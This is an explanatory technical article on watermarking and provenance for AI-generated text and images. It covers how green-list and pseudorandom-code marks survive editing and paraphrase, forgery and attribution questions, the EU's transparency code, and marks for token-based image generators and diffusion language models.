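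Even a long match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, and OLMoTrace's developers warn users against reading it that way. The same passage may appear in hundreds of documents, or the model might have produced it even if none of them had been in the training data. The search also misses answers that restate a document's idea in new words. It requires the full training data, which the developers of most leading commercial models don't publish.

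### Signed records in plain text

Provenance standards also use invisible characters. Wang and colleagues cite the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, as evidence of the growing demand for certified sources. The group's standard defines a manifest, a signed record of who made a file and how. The standard began with media such as photographs and video, whose file formats have room for extra data. Plain text has no such room, so the standard now includes a way to write the manifest into the text itself, using invisible characters called variation selectors. Unicode has 256 of these, one for each possible byte value.

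A manifest contains a digital signature and a hash, a short number computed from the text. If someone changes a word or copies the manifest into a different document, the hash no longer matches the text. This protects against the forgery that WASA's bare strings allow, but someone can still remove the manifest by deleting the invisible characters.

A C2PA manifest identifies whoever signed a text, not the training data behind it. Even if a newspaper signed all its articles and a model trained on them learned to write the variation selectors that encode a manifest, a copied signature wouldn't match the model's new sentences.

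## How well do marks in text survive editing and paraphrase?

A signed manifest stops matching a text as soon as somebody changes one word. A watermark in the choice of words fails more gradually, because each edit destroys only some of the evidence.

### What one edit costs

In a green-list watermark, the detector uses the key and the preceding tokens to work out whether each token is green. If only the previous token matters, someone who replaces one token without knowing the key disturbs two scores. The new token is green only by chance, and so is the token after it, because the detector now checks that token against a different list.

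The 200-token text in the earlier example had 130 green tokens, or 65%, and a z-score of 4.24. Twenty well-separated replacements disturb 40 of its scores and leave 160 alone. The expected number of green tokens falls to

160 × 0.65 + 40 × 0.5 = 124

and the expected z-score falls to 24/√50, or 3.39. Each replacement does more damage if the list depends on more of the preceding text:

| The green list depends on | Scores disturbed | Expected z-score | Unmarked texts that score as high |
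|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed list) | 20 | 3.82 | 1 in 15,000 |
| The previous token | 40 | 3.39 | 1 in 2,900 |
| The previous four tokens | 100 | 2.12 | 1 in 59 |

Edits weaken the mark less when they are close together. If the list depends on the previous token, replacing 20 tokens in a row disturbs only 21 scores, and the z-score stays at about 3.80. Rewriting one paragraph of an article therefore damages the mark less than changing the same number of words throughout. Inserting or deleting 20 scattered words is also slightly less harmful than replacing them, with expected z-scores of 3.64 and 3.58 respectively, because the detector can still recover the correct lists from the surrounding words.

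A longer text can make up for the loss. With a tenth of its words replaced, a text of about 310 tokens provides as much evidence as an unedited text of 200. If a thorough paraphrase leaves only a quarter of the scores undisturbed, the z-score falls to 1.06, and the text would have to be 16 times as long to compensate.

Detection of OpenAI's textGrain drops to 17% after 25% of the words change, according to the headline of Rijo's 2026 report. Replacing a random quarter of the words alters 44% of adjacent pairs and 58% of three-word sequences, so any mark that depends on short sequences loses far more than a quarter of its evidence.

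### Fixed lists

Given the table, an easy remedy is to use the same green list everywhere. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proposed such a watermark in 2023, but it makes the model favour the same words in every context, which anyone who collected enough answers could notice. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, say the scheme is more robust than its rivals but lower in quality.

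They also show that lists based on preceding text are subject to this trade-off. In their simplified model, a text is a string of bits, and each marked bit depends on the ℓ bits before it. The mark survives only if the share of altered bits is well below 1/ℓ. Outsiders can start to find correlations after about 2^(ℓ/2) outputs, when the same preceding bits begin to recur. If ℓ is 20, outsiders need about 1,000 outputs, and the mark survives only if well under 5% of bits are altered. Raising ℓ to 40 increases the number of outputs needed to about a million but halves the share of altered bits the mark can tolerate.

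### Lining a text up with its key

The watermark in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses a long list of random numbers as its key, rather than relying on the preceding words. Each answer starts at a random point in the list and uses one number per word, in order. Replacing a word therefore changes only that word's score.

Inserting or deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, so a simple detector would compare each of them with the wrong number in the key. Kuditipudi and colleagues' detector instead searches for the best alignment between the text and the key, allowing gaps but penalizing them. They measure changes with an edit distance that counts only insertions and deletions, so replacing a word counts as two edits.

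Their guarantees assume that the editor knows nothing about the key beyond what the text reveals. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, note that the guarantees also differ by type of edit. The mark can withstand replacements to a fixed percentage of the text, however long the text is. Once insertions and deletions are allowed, that percentage must shrink towards zero as the required certainty increases.

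The method also limits how much answers can vary. For a given prompt, the starting point in the key determines the whole answer. A key with 10,000 starting points allows at most 10,000 different answers, and a user who keeps sending the same prompt can expect a repeated answer after about 100 requests. Storing more random sequences gives more variety but slows detection. Christ and Gunn estimate that detection work grows in proportion to n²ℓ for a text of n tokens and ℓ stored sequences, which comes to a billion steps when both are 1,000.

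### Codes that correct errors

Error-correcting codes could help a mark survive edits, but their redundancy normally creates patterns outsiders could find. Christ and Gunn solve this with a pseudorandom code, whose codewords look like random bits to anyone without the key. The program generates a fresh codeword for each answer and uses it in place of ordinary random numbers, so the answers still vary freely.

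Suppose the model is choosing its next bit, and the probability of a 1 is p. If the codeword's bit is 1, the program writes a 1 with probability p + min(p, 1 − p). If the codeword's bit is 0, the probability is p − min(p, 1 − p). When p is 0.5, the program copies the codeword. When p is 0.9, it writes a 1 every time the codeword has a 1, and 80% of the time when the codeword has a 0. The average is still the model's 0.9, but the text matches the codeword only 60% of the time. Predictable text therefore has errors in its copy of the codeword before anyone edits it.

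The detector's key includes a long list of small groups of positions. In an undamaged codeword, each group contains an even number of 1s. In unrelated text, about half the groups do. If a share e of the bits is wrong, a group of t positions still passes this check with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2

With five positions in each group, 66% of groups pass when a tenth of the bits are wrong, and 51.6% pass when a quarter are. Over 10,000 independent checks, even 51.6% would be more than three standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. Smaller groups survive more damage, but an outsider could find them by trying every combination of positions. Christ and Gunn therefore let the size of the groups grow slowly with the length of the code.

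Their first theorem on text covers random replacements. For any fixed error rate below one half, an undetectable watermark exists that remains readable even if each bit flips independently at that rate. The second theorem also allows random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. In both cases, the watermark also survives cropping if the remaining text has enough entropy. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions, mainly that slightly corrupted codewords from a random linear code look random to any efficient program.

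The assumption that edits are independent matters because people don't choose their edits at random, word by word. Golowich and Moitra note that a small change to the proof extends the first theorem to replacements that an adversary chooses, but that the second needs an extra condition. Christ and Gunn describe this condition as, roughly, that the text has few repeated words. Golowich and Moitra consider it much stronger than that, because it treats the model's choices as if earlier words had no influence on later ones.

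Their own theorem covers any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions, chosen by an adversary, up to a constant fraction of the text. Each token stands for a numbered position in the codeword, whatever its place in the text. Inserting a word near the start therefore doesn't change what the later tokens contribute. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The size of the vocabulary must grow with the level of security. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of tokens as single units if the vocabulary is too small, but one edit would then spoil a whole group.
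- On average, the model must have at least a fixed share of the greatest possible freedom at each token. The maximum for a 50,000-token vocabulary is 15.6 bits, so a share of 10% would be about 1.6 bits per token.
- There must be keyed functions whose outputs look random on random inputs, even though each output depends on only a few bits of the input.

Later work tries to relax these conditions. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) explains that a code for watermarking a language model has to survive edits to nearly half of its symbols, even if the finished text will be edited far less, because errors introduced by predictable text use up most of that tolerance. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) studies codes that carry more of a message per symbol and let anyone encode a message without being able to detect one.

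These theorems guarantee that failures become negligible as texts and keys grow, but not that a 300-word answer is long enough. Golowich and Moitra designed their scheme to withstand edits by people who want to improve a text, or who make little effort to hide its origin, such as a student working just before a deadline.

### Marks on meaning

A paraphrase changes most of the words but keeps most of the meaning, so another approach is to mark the meaning. SemStamp, which Abe Hou and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns each sentence into an embedding. The key divides the space of embeddings into regions, and the previous sentence determines which regions are valid. The model generates candidates for the next sentence until one falls in a valid region. A paraphrase usually has a similar embedding, so it often stays in the same region. A successor, k-SemStamp, draws the regions around clusters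 of related sentences so that fewer paraphrases cross a border.

These marks require extra computation and provide fewer pieces of evidence. If a quarter of the regions are valid, the model has to write four drafts per sentence on average. About one in a million unmarked ten-sentence texts would have every sentence in a valid region by chance. If a paraphrase moves three sentences of a marked text out of valid regions, the evidence is much weaker, since about one in 285 unmarked texts would have at least seven sentences in valid regions.

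Ardoin and colleagues add a signature to a model's internal calculations. To test whether it survives paraphrase, they rewrote marked answers with Dipper, which rephrases several sentences at a time, and then tried to distinguish them from human writing. Paraphrasing reduced detection accuracy less than it did for a green-list watermark, and only slightly when the model had been writing freely. They suggest this may be because the signal lies in higher-level features spread over many tokens.

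The comparison has a weakness, because they paraphrased only the machine-written texts. When they also paraphrased the human-written ones, accuracy fell slightly, and the detector attributed some human writing to the model. A detector that looks beyond exact words may be responding partly to the paraphrasing program's style. WASA's regenerated marks raise a similar doubt, because they also identify a text that no longer contains the original mark.

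### Keeping a log

A provider could avoid these difficulties by recording everything its model writes and searching the record for a suspect text. This leaves the model's output unchanged, and a search that accepts close matches can find edited copies.

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) gives three reasons why providers avoid such a log. A leak could expose private information, and data protection law makes storage burdensome. Some business customers pay for a service that retains nothing. And if the public could check texts against the log, the provider would have to update it continuously and search all of it for each query.

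A text's presence in the log also doesn't prove that the model originated it. If a user pastes in a page of *The Hobbit* and asks the model to copy it, the page enters the log. Song and Shahabi therefore exclude passages the model was almost certain to write, for much the same reason that a watermark needs entropy.

### A limit for text and images alike

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark for text or images can withstand every attacker, under two assumptions. Attackers must be able to judge whether an output is still good, and to make random changes that often keep it good and eventually lead to other good outputs. The result concerns determined attackers, so a mark can still be useful against ordinary editing. It also gives no reason to expect marks in images to survive such attacks if marks in text do not.

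### Who is responsible for an edited sentence?

Suppose a model writes a 200-token passage that calls a medicine safe for children, and somebody changes "safe" to "unsafe". With a green list that depends on the previous token, the expected z-score falls from 4.24 to 4.20. The detector will still report the provider's mark, even though the text now makes the opposite claim. Anyone can forge a statement like this without knowing the key, and a mark that survives more edits lets a forger change more of the text.

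Marks on meaning offer limited protection against edits that change the meaning. Chiang and Lee found that embeddings of whole passages barely distinguish antonyms from synonyms, so a sentence-level mark could survive a change from "safe" to "unsafe" as easily as it survives a faithful paraphrase.

Song and Shahabi's framework makes the conflict precise. They start with a ledger, an ideal log of every prompt and answer, and select the passages in it that the provider should answer for. A closeness rule Φ then determines which edited versions also count. For a text s, the ideal answer is

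A(s) = 1 if Φ(y, s) holds for some selected passage y, and A(s) = 0 otherwise

One possible rule is that s and y have the same length and differ in at most r places. A watermark detector D is faithful if D(s) = A(s) with overwhelming probability, even when somebody has chosen s after seeing many marked answers and many of the detector's decisions. The detector has to achieve this with a short key, without access to the ledger. It can fail in two ways:

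- In a false negative, D(s) = 0 but A(s) = 1. The detector rejects a text that is close to something the model wrote. Robustness means preventing this.
- In a false positive, D(s) = 1 but A(s) = 0. The detector accepts a text that isn't close to anything the model wrote. Soundness means preventing this.

The "unsafe" passage differs from the original in one place, so attributing it to the provider is correct if Φ counts changed words. The fault lies in that choice of Φ. If Φ required the same meaning, the attribution would be a false positive, but Song and Shahabi's definition needs a rule that a program can compute efficiently, and nobody has a reliable formula for whether two texts mean the same thing. Counting changes works better for images because changing what a picture shows usually means changing many pixels, though changing one digit on a photographed sign could be enough.

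Even when the rule only counts changes, a robust detector can accept too many of them. Song and Shahabi give an example based on Christ and Gunn's method. Suppose a code of 1,000 bits tolerates 200 errors, and its designer reserves 80 of them for errors caused by predictable text. The designer can then promise to recognise texts with up to 120 edits. If a user asks the model for random bits, the output is unpredictable, so the reserved 80 go unused. The detector will then still accept the answer after someone changes 160 bits, even though the ideal rule allows only 120.

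A digital signature prevents this kind of forgery but makes the mark less robust. Christ and Gunn add a public check that identifies which part of a text the model wrote, and prove that no efficient program can make the check attribute words to the model that it didn't write. In Song and Shahabi's version, the program divides an answer into blocks and hides a signature of each block in the next one. The hidden signature can survive some errors, but the check fails if even a comma changes in the signed block.

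Christ and Gunn keep the robust detector alongside the signature, so a provider could check the altered passage for both. The watermark would show that the text closely resembles the model's writing, and the failed signature would show that the provider doesn't vouch for the exact wording. Song and Shahabi hope for a signature that tolerates mild edits and conjecture that one is possible, but its designers would still have to decide which edits count as mild.

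Publishing the detector creates a further risk. Song and Shahabi note that existing code-based marks are provably not robust against people who have the detection key, as opposed to people who can only submit texts and see the results. The guarantees for earlier codes also assumed that editors hadn't studied other marked texts. Ideal pseudorandom codes, which Omar Alrabiah and colleagues introduced in 2025, remove that assumption for replacements.

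### What the EU requires for text and images

The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect in August 2026, but systems already on the market then had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can meet this duty. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

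The Code treats images and free-form text differently:

| | Images | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Required marks | Signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark | An imperceptible watermark |
| Access to the watermark detector | Open to the public if the public may see the content | Providers may limit it to verified experts |
| Ordinary changes to withstand | Compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots | Word substitution, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrase, translation and back |

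The Code requires only one mark for free-form text, for the stated reason that such text cannot carry metadata, although C2PA manifests can now be embedded in it as invisible characters. Text inside a PDF, Word document or web page needs both marks because those formats can carry metadata. The exemption for very short text doesn't cover free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though the Code states that a mark in such text may be less reliable than one in a very long text.

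Providers may also restrict access to text detectors, because this lower reliability means the results could mislead the public. They must still give access to verified users with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The restriction lasts only until better detectors become standard. Providers may also log their output, and the Code suggests that logging may suit text, but neither a log nor a fingerprint is enough on its own.

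The Code sets no minimum detection rate after a paraphrase or any other change. Providers have to make their marks withstand such changes as far as is technically feasible, and they test their systems against internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two providers could therefore both comply even if one's marks survive editing much better than the other's.

Providers must also measure whether their systems can detect when somebody has altered a mark to misrepresent where content came from. In an image, the signed metadata can reveal a change while the watermark survives it. A provider of plain text must rely on a single watermark for both, and the better that watermark withstands word changes, the less it can reveal them.

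## Does the difference remain when images are made of tokens?

Some generators don't fit the division Wang and colleagues draw between continuous images and discrete text. Some image generators choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and some language models start with a row of blanks and fill in words in no fixed order, much as a diffusion model turns noise into a picture. These systems help show which problems come from tokens and which have other causes.

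### Pictures written one token at a time

An autoregressive image generator predicts one token after another, as a chatbot does. Its developer first trains a tokenizer with three parts. An encoder turns each cell of a grid laid over the picture into a list of numbers, zᵢ. A quantizer replaces each list with the closest entry in a codebook, which is a fixed table of such lists, and the position of that entry in the table becomes the token:

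sᵢ = the j that minimises ‖zᵢ − Cⱼ‖²

To make a new picture, the generator samples a full set of tokens, and a decoder turns their codebook entries into pixels. *UniMark* (2026) describes two common orders for generating these tokens. LlamaGen works row by row, like a page of text, while VAR starts with a coarse version of the whole picture and adds finer ones.

The image generator Taming represents a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 tokens from a codebook of 16,384. A sequence about as long as a short chatbot answer therefore determines all 196,608 colour values in the picture.

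*Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) applied Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green lists to Taming and two other generators. At each step, the program added 2 to the scores of a quarter of the codebook's tokens. The watermark changes what the picture shows instead of adding a faint pattern over it.

### Tokens that don't come back

A detector has to convert the finished picture back into tokens before it can count the green ones. The same step is almost harmless for text. If GPT-4o writes "consistent" as the two tokens "cons" and "istent", its tokenizer will read the word back as one token, but such cases are rare. In 1,000 answers from a Llama 3.1 model, 99.5% of the tokens came back unchanged. Jovanović and colleagues found much larger losses in Taming's pictures:

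| Change to the picture before re-encoding | Tokens that match |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| JPEG compression to quality 25 | 31% |
| Blur | 26% |
| Added noise | 17% |
| Doubled brightness | 11% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 2% |
| Left-to-right flip | 1% |

Developers train image tokenizers to turn a picture into tokens and back into nearly the same picture. That training doesn't require tokens that are turned into a picture to turn back into the same tokens. Sound has the same problem. When researchers turned tokens from Moshi, a speech generator, into audio and back, only 36% of them stayed the same.

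The losses compound when each green list depends on the previous token, because a score survives only if both tokens do. Suppose 60% of 255 scored tokens are green, compared with 25% by chance, which gives a z-score of 12.9. If each token survives re-encoding with probability 0.66, independently of the others, 44% of the scores survive and the expected z-score falls to 5.6. After JPEG compression, only about 10% of the scores survive and the expected z-score falls to 1.2, which about one in nine unmarked images would reach by chance.

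### Repairing the round trip

Jovanović and colleagues reduced the loss by training the decoder and a copy of the encoder to agree with each other. If ẑ is the grid of codebook entries that the generator chose, D is the decoder, E′ is the copied encoder and a is a random alteration such as compression, training minimises the average of

‖ẑ − E′(a(D(ẑ)))‖²

A second loss keeps the decoder's images close to those it made before finetuning. The codebook and the original encoder stay fixed because the generator learned from their tokens. For Taming, finetuning took two hours on 16 GPUs and raised the share of matching tokens in unaltered images to more than 80% in most cases.

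It couldn't help with flips and crops, which move every part of the picture to a different cell. The researchers added a separate pixel-level watermark for these, which hides a different message in each quarter of the picture. A program can use the positions of the four messages to work out how the picture was flipped, rotated or cropped, and then undo the change. The table gives detection rates for Taming when 1% of unmarked pictures are wrongly flagged.

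| Version | Unaltered | Compression, blur, noise, lighting | Flips, rotations, crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 99% | 26% | 1% |
| Retrained | 100% | 45% | 1% |
| Retrained on altered pictures | 100% | 92% | 1% |
| With the four messages added | 98% | 83% | 82% |

The four messages lowered the rate in the middle column because moderate colour changes sometimes caused the program to correct for a rotation or crop that had never happened.

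Four conventional watermarks, which alter the pixels of a finished image, did about as well as the retrained token mark under compression and noise. They did worse when an attacker added noise and then used a diffusion model to remove it. On Taming, the token mark survived this attack 70% of the time, compared with 3% to 40% for the conventional watermarks.

Another remedy is to reduce the effect of tokens that change during re-encoding. In *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) noticed that a token and its replacement tend to have similar codebook entries. They sorted the tokens into 100 or 200 clusters and let the key favour a cluster instead of individual tokens. The replacement often falls in the same cluster as the original, which preserves the evidence of the watermark. The method is distortion-free, and it detected 96% to 99% of marked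 pictures from the generator Emu3 at a 1% false-positive rate. A strong ordinary green list reached 94% to 97%, so the main gain is over other distortion-free marks, most of which did far worse. *ClusterMark* (2025) also puts similar tokens on the same list, and reports much better resistance to image changes.

A model that generates both text and images can put the same watermark in both. Jovanović and colleagues used the model Chameleon to generate short illustrated articles, then replaced some of the text tokens at random. With enough replacements, the detection rate from the text alone fell to almost zero. Also counting the green tokens from an undamaged illustration kept the rate above 94%.

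### A fingerprint left by the codebook

Tokens also give pictures a passive fingerprint that has no counterpart in text. Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, trained a network to run a generator's decoder backwards. For a picture that the generator made, the recovered lists of numbers should lie almost exactly on codebook entries. For a photograph, or a picture from a generator with a different codebook, they usually fall between entries. The investigator measures the gap:

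L = ‖f − f_Z‖

where f is the recovered grid and f_Z is the same grid after each list has moved to its nearest entry. For some generators, a second measure, based on how well the picture survives a trip through both networks, improved the results.

Across six generators, the method detected at least 99% of a generator's images in nearly every comparison, with a low of 85.6%, at a 1% false-positive rate. For the generator RAR, it still detected 96.1% of images after JPEG compression to quality 60 and 80.5% after blurring. The method requires the generator's encoder, decoder and codebook, which are public for many of these models.

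The measurement would be useless for text because a tokenizer can represent any sentence exactly, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

### A text code in an image's starting noise

Methods have also moved from text to images. Christ and Gunn suggested that the pseudorandom codes they built for text could in principle watermark any medium, as long as a detector can approximately recover the generator's random numbers. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) applied such a code to Stable Diffusion.

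That model starts from a grid of 16,384 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, in which positive and negative values are equally likely. The program draws the numbers as usual, giving yᵢ at position i, but takes each sign from a codeword c whose entries are +1 or −1:

zᵢ = cᵢ · |yᵢ|

Without the key, both the codeword and the noise look random. The model then makes the picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then tests whether the noise's signs fit the code.

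This mark has the same room whatever the prompt, because the starting noise of an image always has 16,384 values whose signs can carry it. Some prompts, by contrast, leave a language model almost no choice of words. Gunn and colleagues could hide 512 bits in an image and still read them after various attacks, or up to 2,500 bits if nobody attacked the image. At the 0.066 bits per token of the earlier green-list example, hiding 512 bits would take at least 7,700 tokens of text.

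The detector found the mark in every unaltered test picture at a 1% false-positive rate, and in 94% after compression heavy enough to blur them. Gunn and colleagues also trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. The network did no better than chance on new pictures, although it learned to recognise every other watermark they tried. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the mark is undetectable, because the theorem behind the method requires stricter settings than the experiments used. They advise against relying on the method where undetectability is critical.

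### Language models that fill in blanks

This method can't be transferred directly back to text, even when the language model also uses diffusion. Such a model starts with a row of identical blanks, which have no random signs to replace. It then fills in tokens over several steps, often many at once and in any order. *dgMARK* (2026) names Mercury and Gemini Diffusion as commercial examples.

Ordinary text watermarks have trouble here too, because the previous token may still be blank when the program needs it to choose a green list. The simplest fix is to mark a token only if its predecessor is already in place. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) detected this watermark in 63% of texts from the model LLaDA and 49% from the model Dream, at a 1% false-positive rate.

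Their own method uses the model's predictions for the blanks. It changes the probability p(v) of each word v to a value proportional to

p(v) · exp(δ · A(v)) · exp(δ · B(v))

where A(v) is the probability that v will turn out green, given the likely previous words, and B(v) is the probability that the next word will be green if v comes before it. Suppose the previous blank will be "cold" with probability 0.7 and "damp" with probability 0.3. If "grey" is green after "cold" but red after "damp", A is 0.7. With δ set to 4, this term adds 2.8 to the score for "grey", instead of the full 4 it would add if "cold" were certain.

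Detection rose to 99% for both models, on texts averaging 275 and 213 tokens, using the same detector as ordinary green lists. The mark lowered LLaDA's average score on six standard tests from 59.4% to 56.0% but barely changed Dream's.

Later methods depend less on word order. *LR-DWM* (2026) uses the neighbours on both sides of a token, and *dgMARK* puts its signal into the order in which the model fills the blanks. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhao, 2026) steers a numerical summary of the entire text, so detection doesn't require knowing which words were present when the model chose each token.

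### From captions to pictures

A source signal in text can also disappear when another model turns the text into a picture. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models, to each describe the same 10,000 pictures three times, requesting more detail each time. A classifier trained on 80% of the captions identified which model wrote each remaining caption 99.70% of the time.

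The researchers then fed the captions to image generators and trained a second classifier to tell from the new picture alone which model had written its caption. Its best score was 49.85%, on pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, where guessing would score 33.3%. The same kind of classifier scored 76.7% when sorting ordinary photographs by the collection they came from, so it could learn subtle differences between pictures. People showed a similar gap, scoring 78.37% on captions and 41.63% on pictures.

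The experiment measures how much of the caption writer's style reaches the picture. One generator made all the pictures in each comparison, so its own fingerprint was the same in every class and couldn't help distinguish them. The result therefore doesn't mean that images have weaker fingerprints than text.

Tao and colleagues also looked for where that style gets lost. Image generators first convert a caption into embeddings, and a simple classifier could still identify the writer from these 99.74% of the time with one common encoder and 94.14% with another. The loss therefore comes later, when the generator draws the picture. Gemini used about five basic colour words per caption and GPT-4o about two, but the pictures showed no matching difference. One caption described a high-angle view, but the resulting picture was at eye level. A picture can hold far more information than a caption,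 but this doesn't help preserve the style if the generator doesn't reproduce the caption's details.

### Marking the content of an image

A developer can avoid this loss by placing a mark in the numbers that the generator itself uses to decide what to draw. Nie, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Image Generative Models using Latent Fingerprints*, did this for StyleGAN2, a GAN, and for a latent diffusion model. Both turn random input into a list of numbers w that controls the picture's content. The researchers found the directions in which w varies across many pictures, reserved 64 of them for a user's key, and set

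w = Uα + σVφ

Here V contains the reserved directions, U contains the rest, α is the ordinary random content, φ is the 64-bit key, and σ is the strength of the mark. A program reads the key by searching for the α and φ that best reproduce the suspect picture.

Nie and colleagues' method correctly recovered all 64 bits in 98.3% to 99.9% of unaltered pictures. On faces from StyleGAN2, the quality measure worsened from 7.24 to 8.59. The directions with the most variation are easiest to read but change the content most. Nie and colleagues used those with the least variation for these tests. An earlier method added a fixed pattern to the pixels, which survived blurring only when it was strong enough to see.

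A picture's content can carry a watermark through small changes. For example, a face can have slightly different hair and still satisfy the same request.

### What tokens are responsible for

Discreteness alone doesn't make small changes noticeable or harmful. When Taming's tokenizer re-encodes one of its pictures, about a third of the tokens change, yet the new tokens decode to nearly the same picture. Changing a third of the tokens in an article would usually ruin it, because so much of a text's meaning can depend on a single word.

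Discreteness removes the space for a faint signal in the finished work. A token-based image generator regains that space when its decoder turns tokens into pixels, which is how Jovanović and colleagues could add four hidden messages afterwards. Ordinary text has no such layer beneath its words, apart from invisible characters, which anyone can delete. However, a detector can recover a text's tokens almost perfectly, while a detector for token-based images has to handle errors in the recovered tokens even when nobody has attacked the watermark.

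Other difficulties depend on how the generator makes its random choices and whether a detector can reconstruct them. A chatbot that switches to filling in blanks instead of writing left to right will need a different watermark, even if its answers read the same. An image generator that switches from diffusion to tokens no longer has the starting noise that carried Gunn and colleagues' code, but its developer can use green lists instead.
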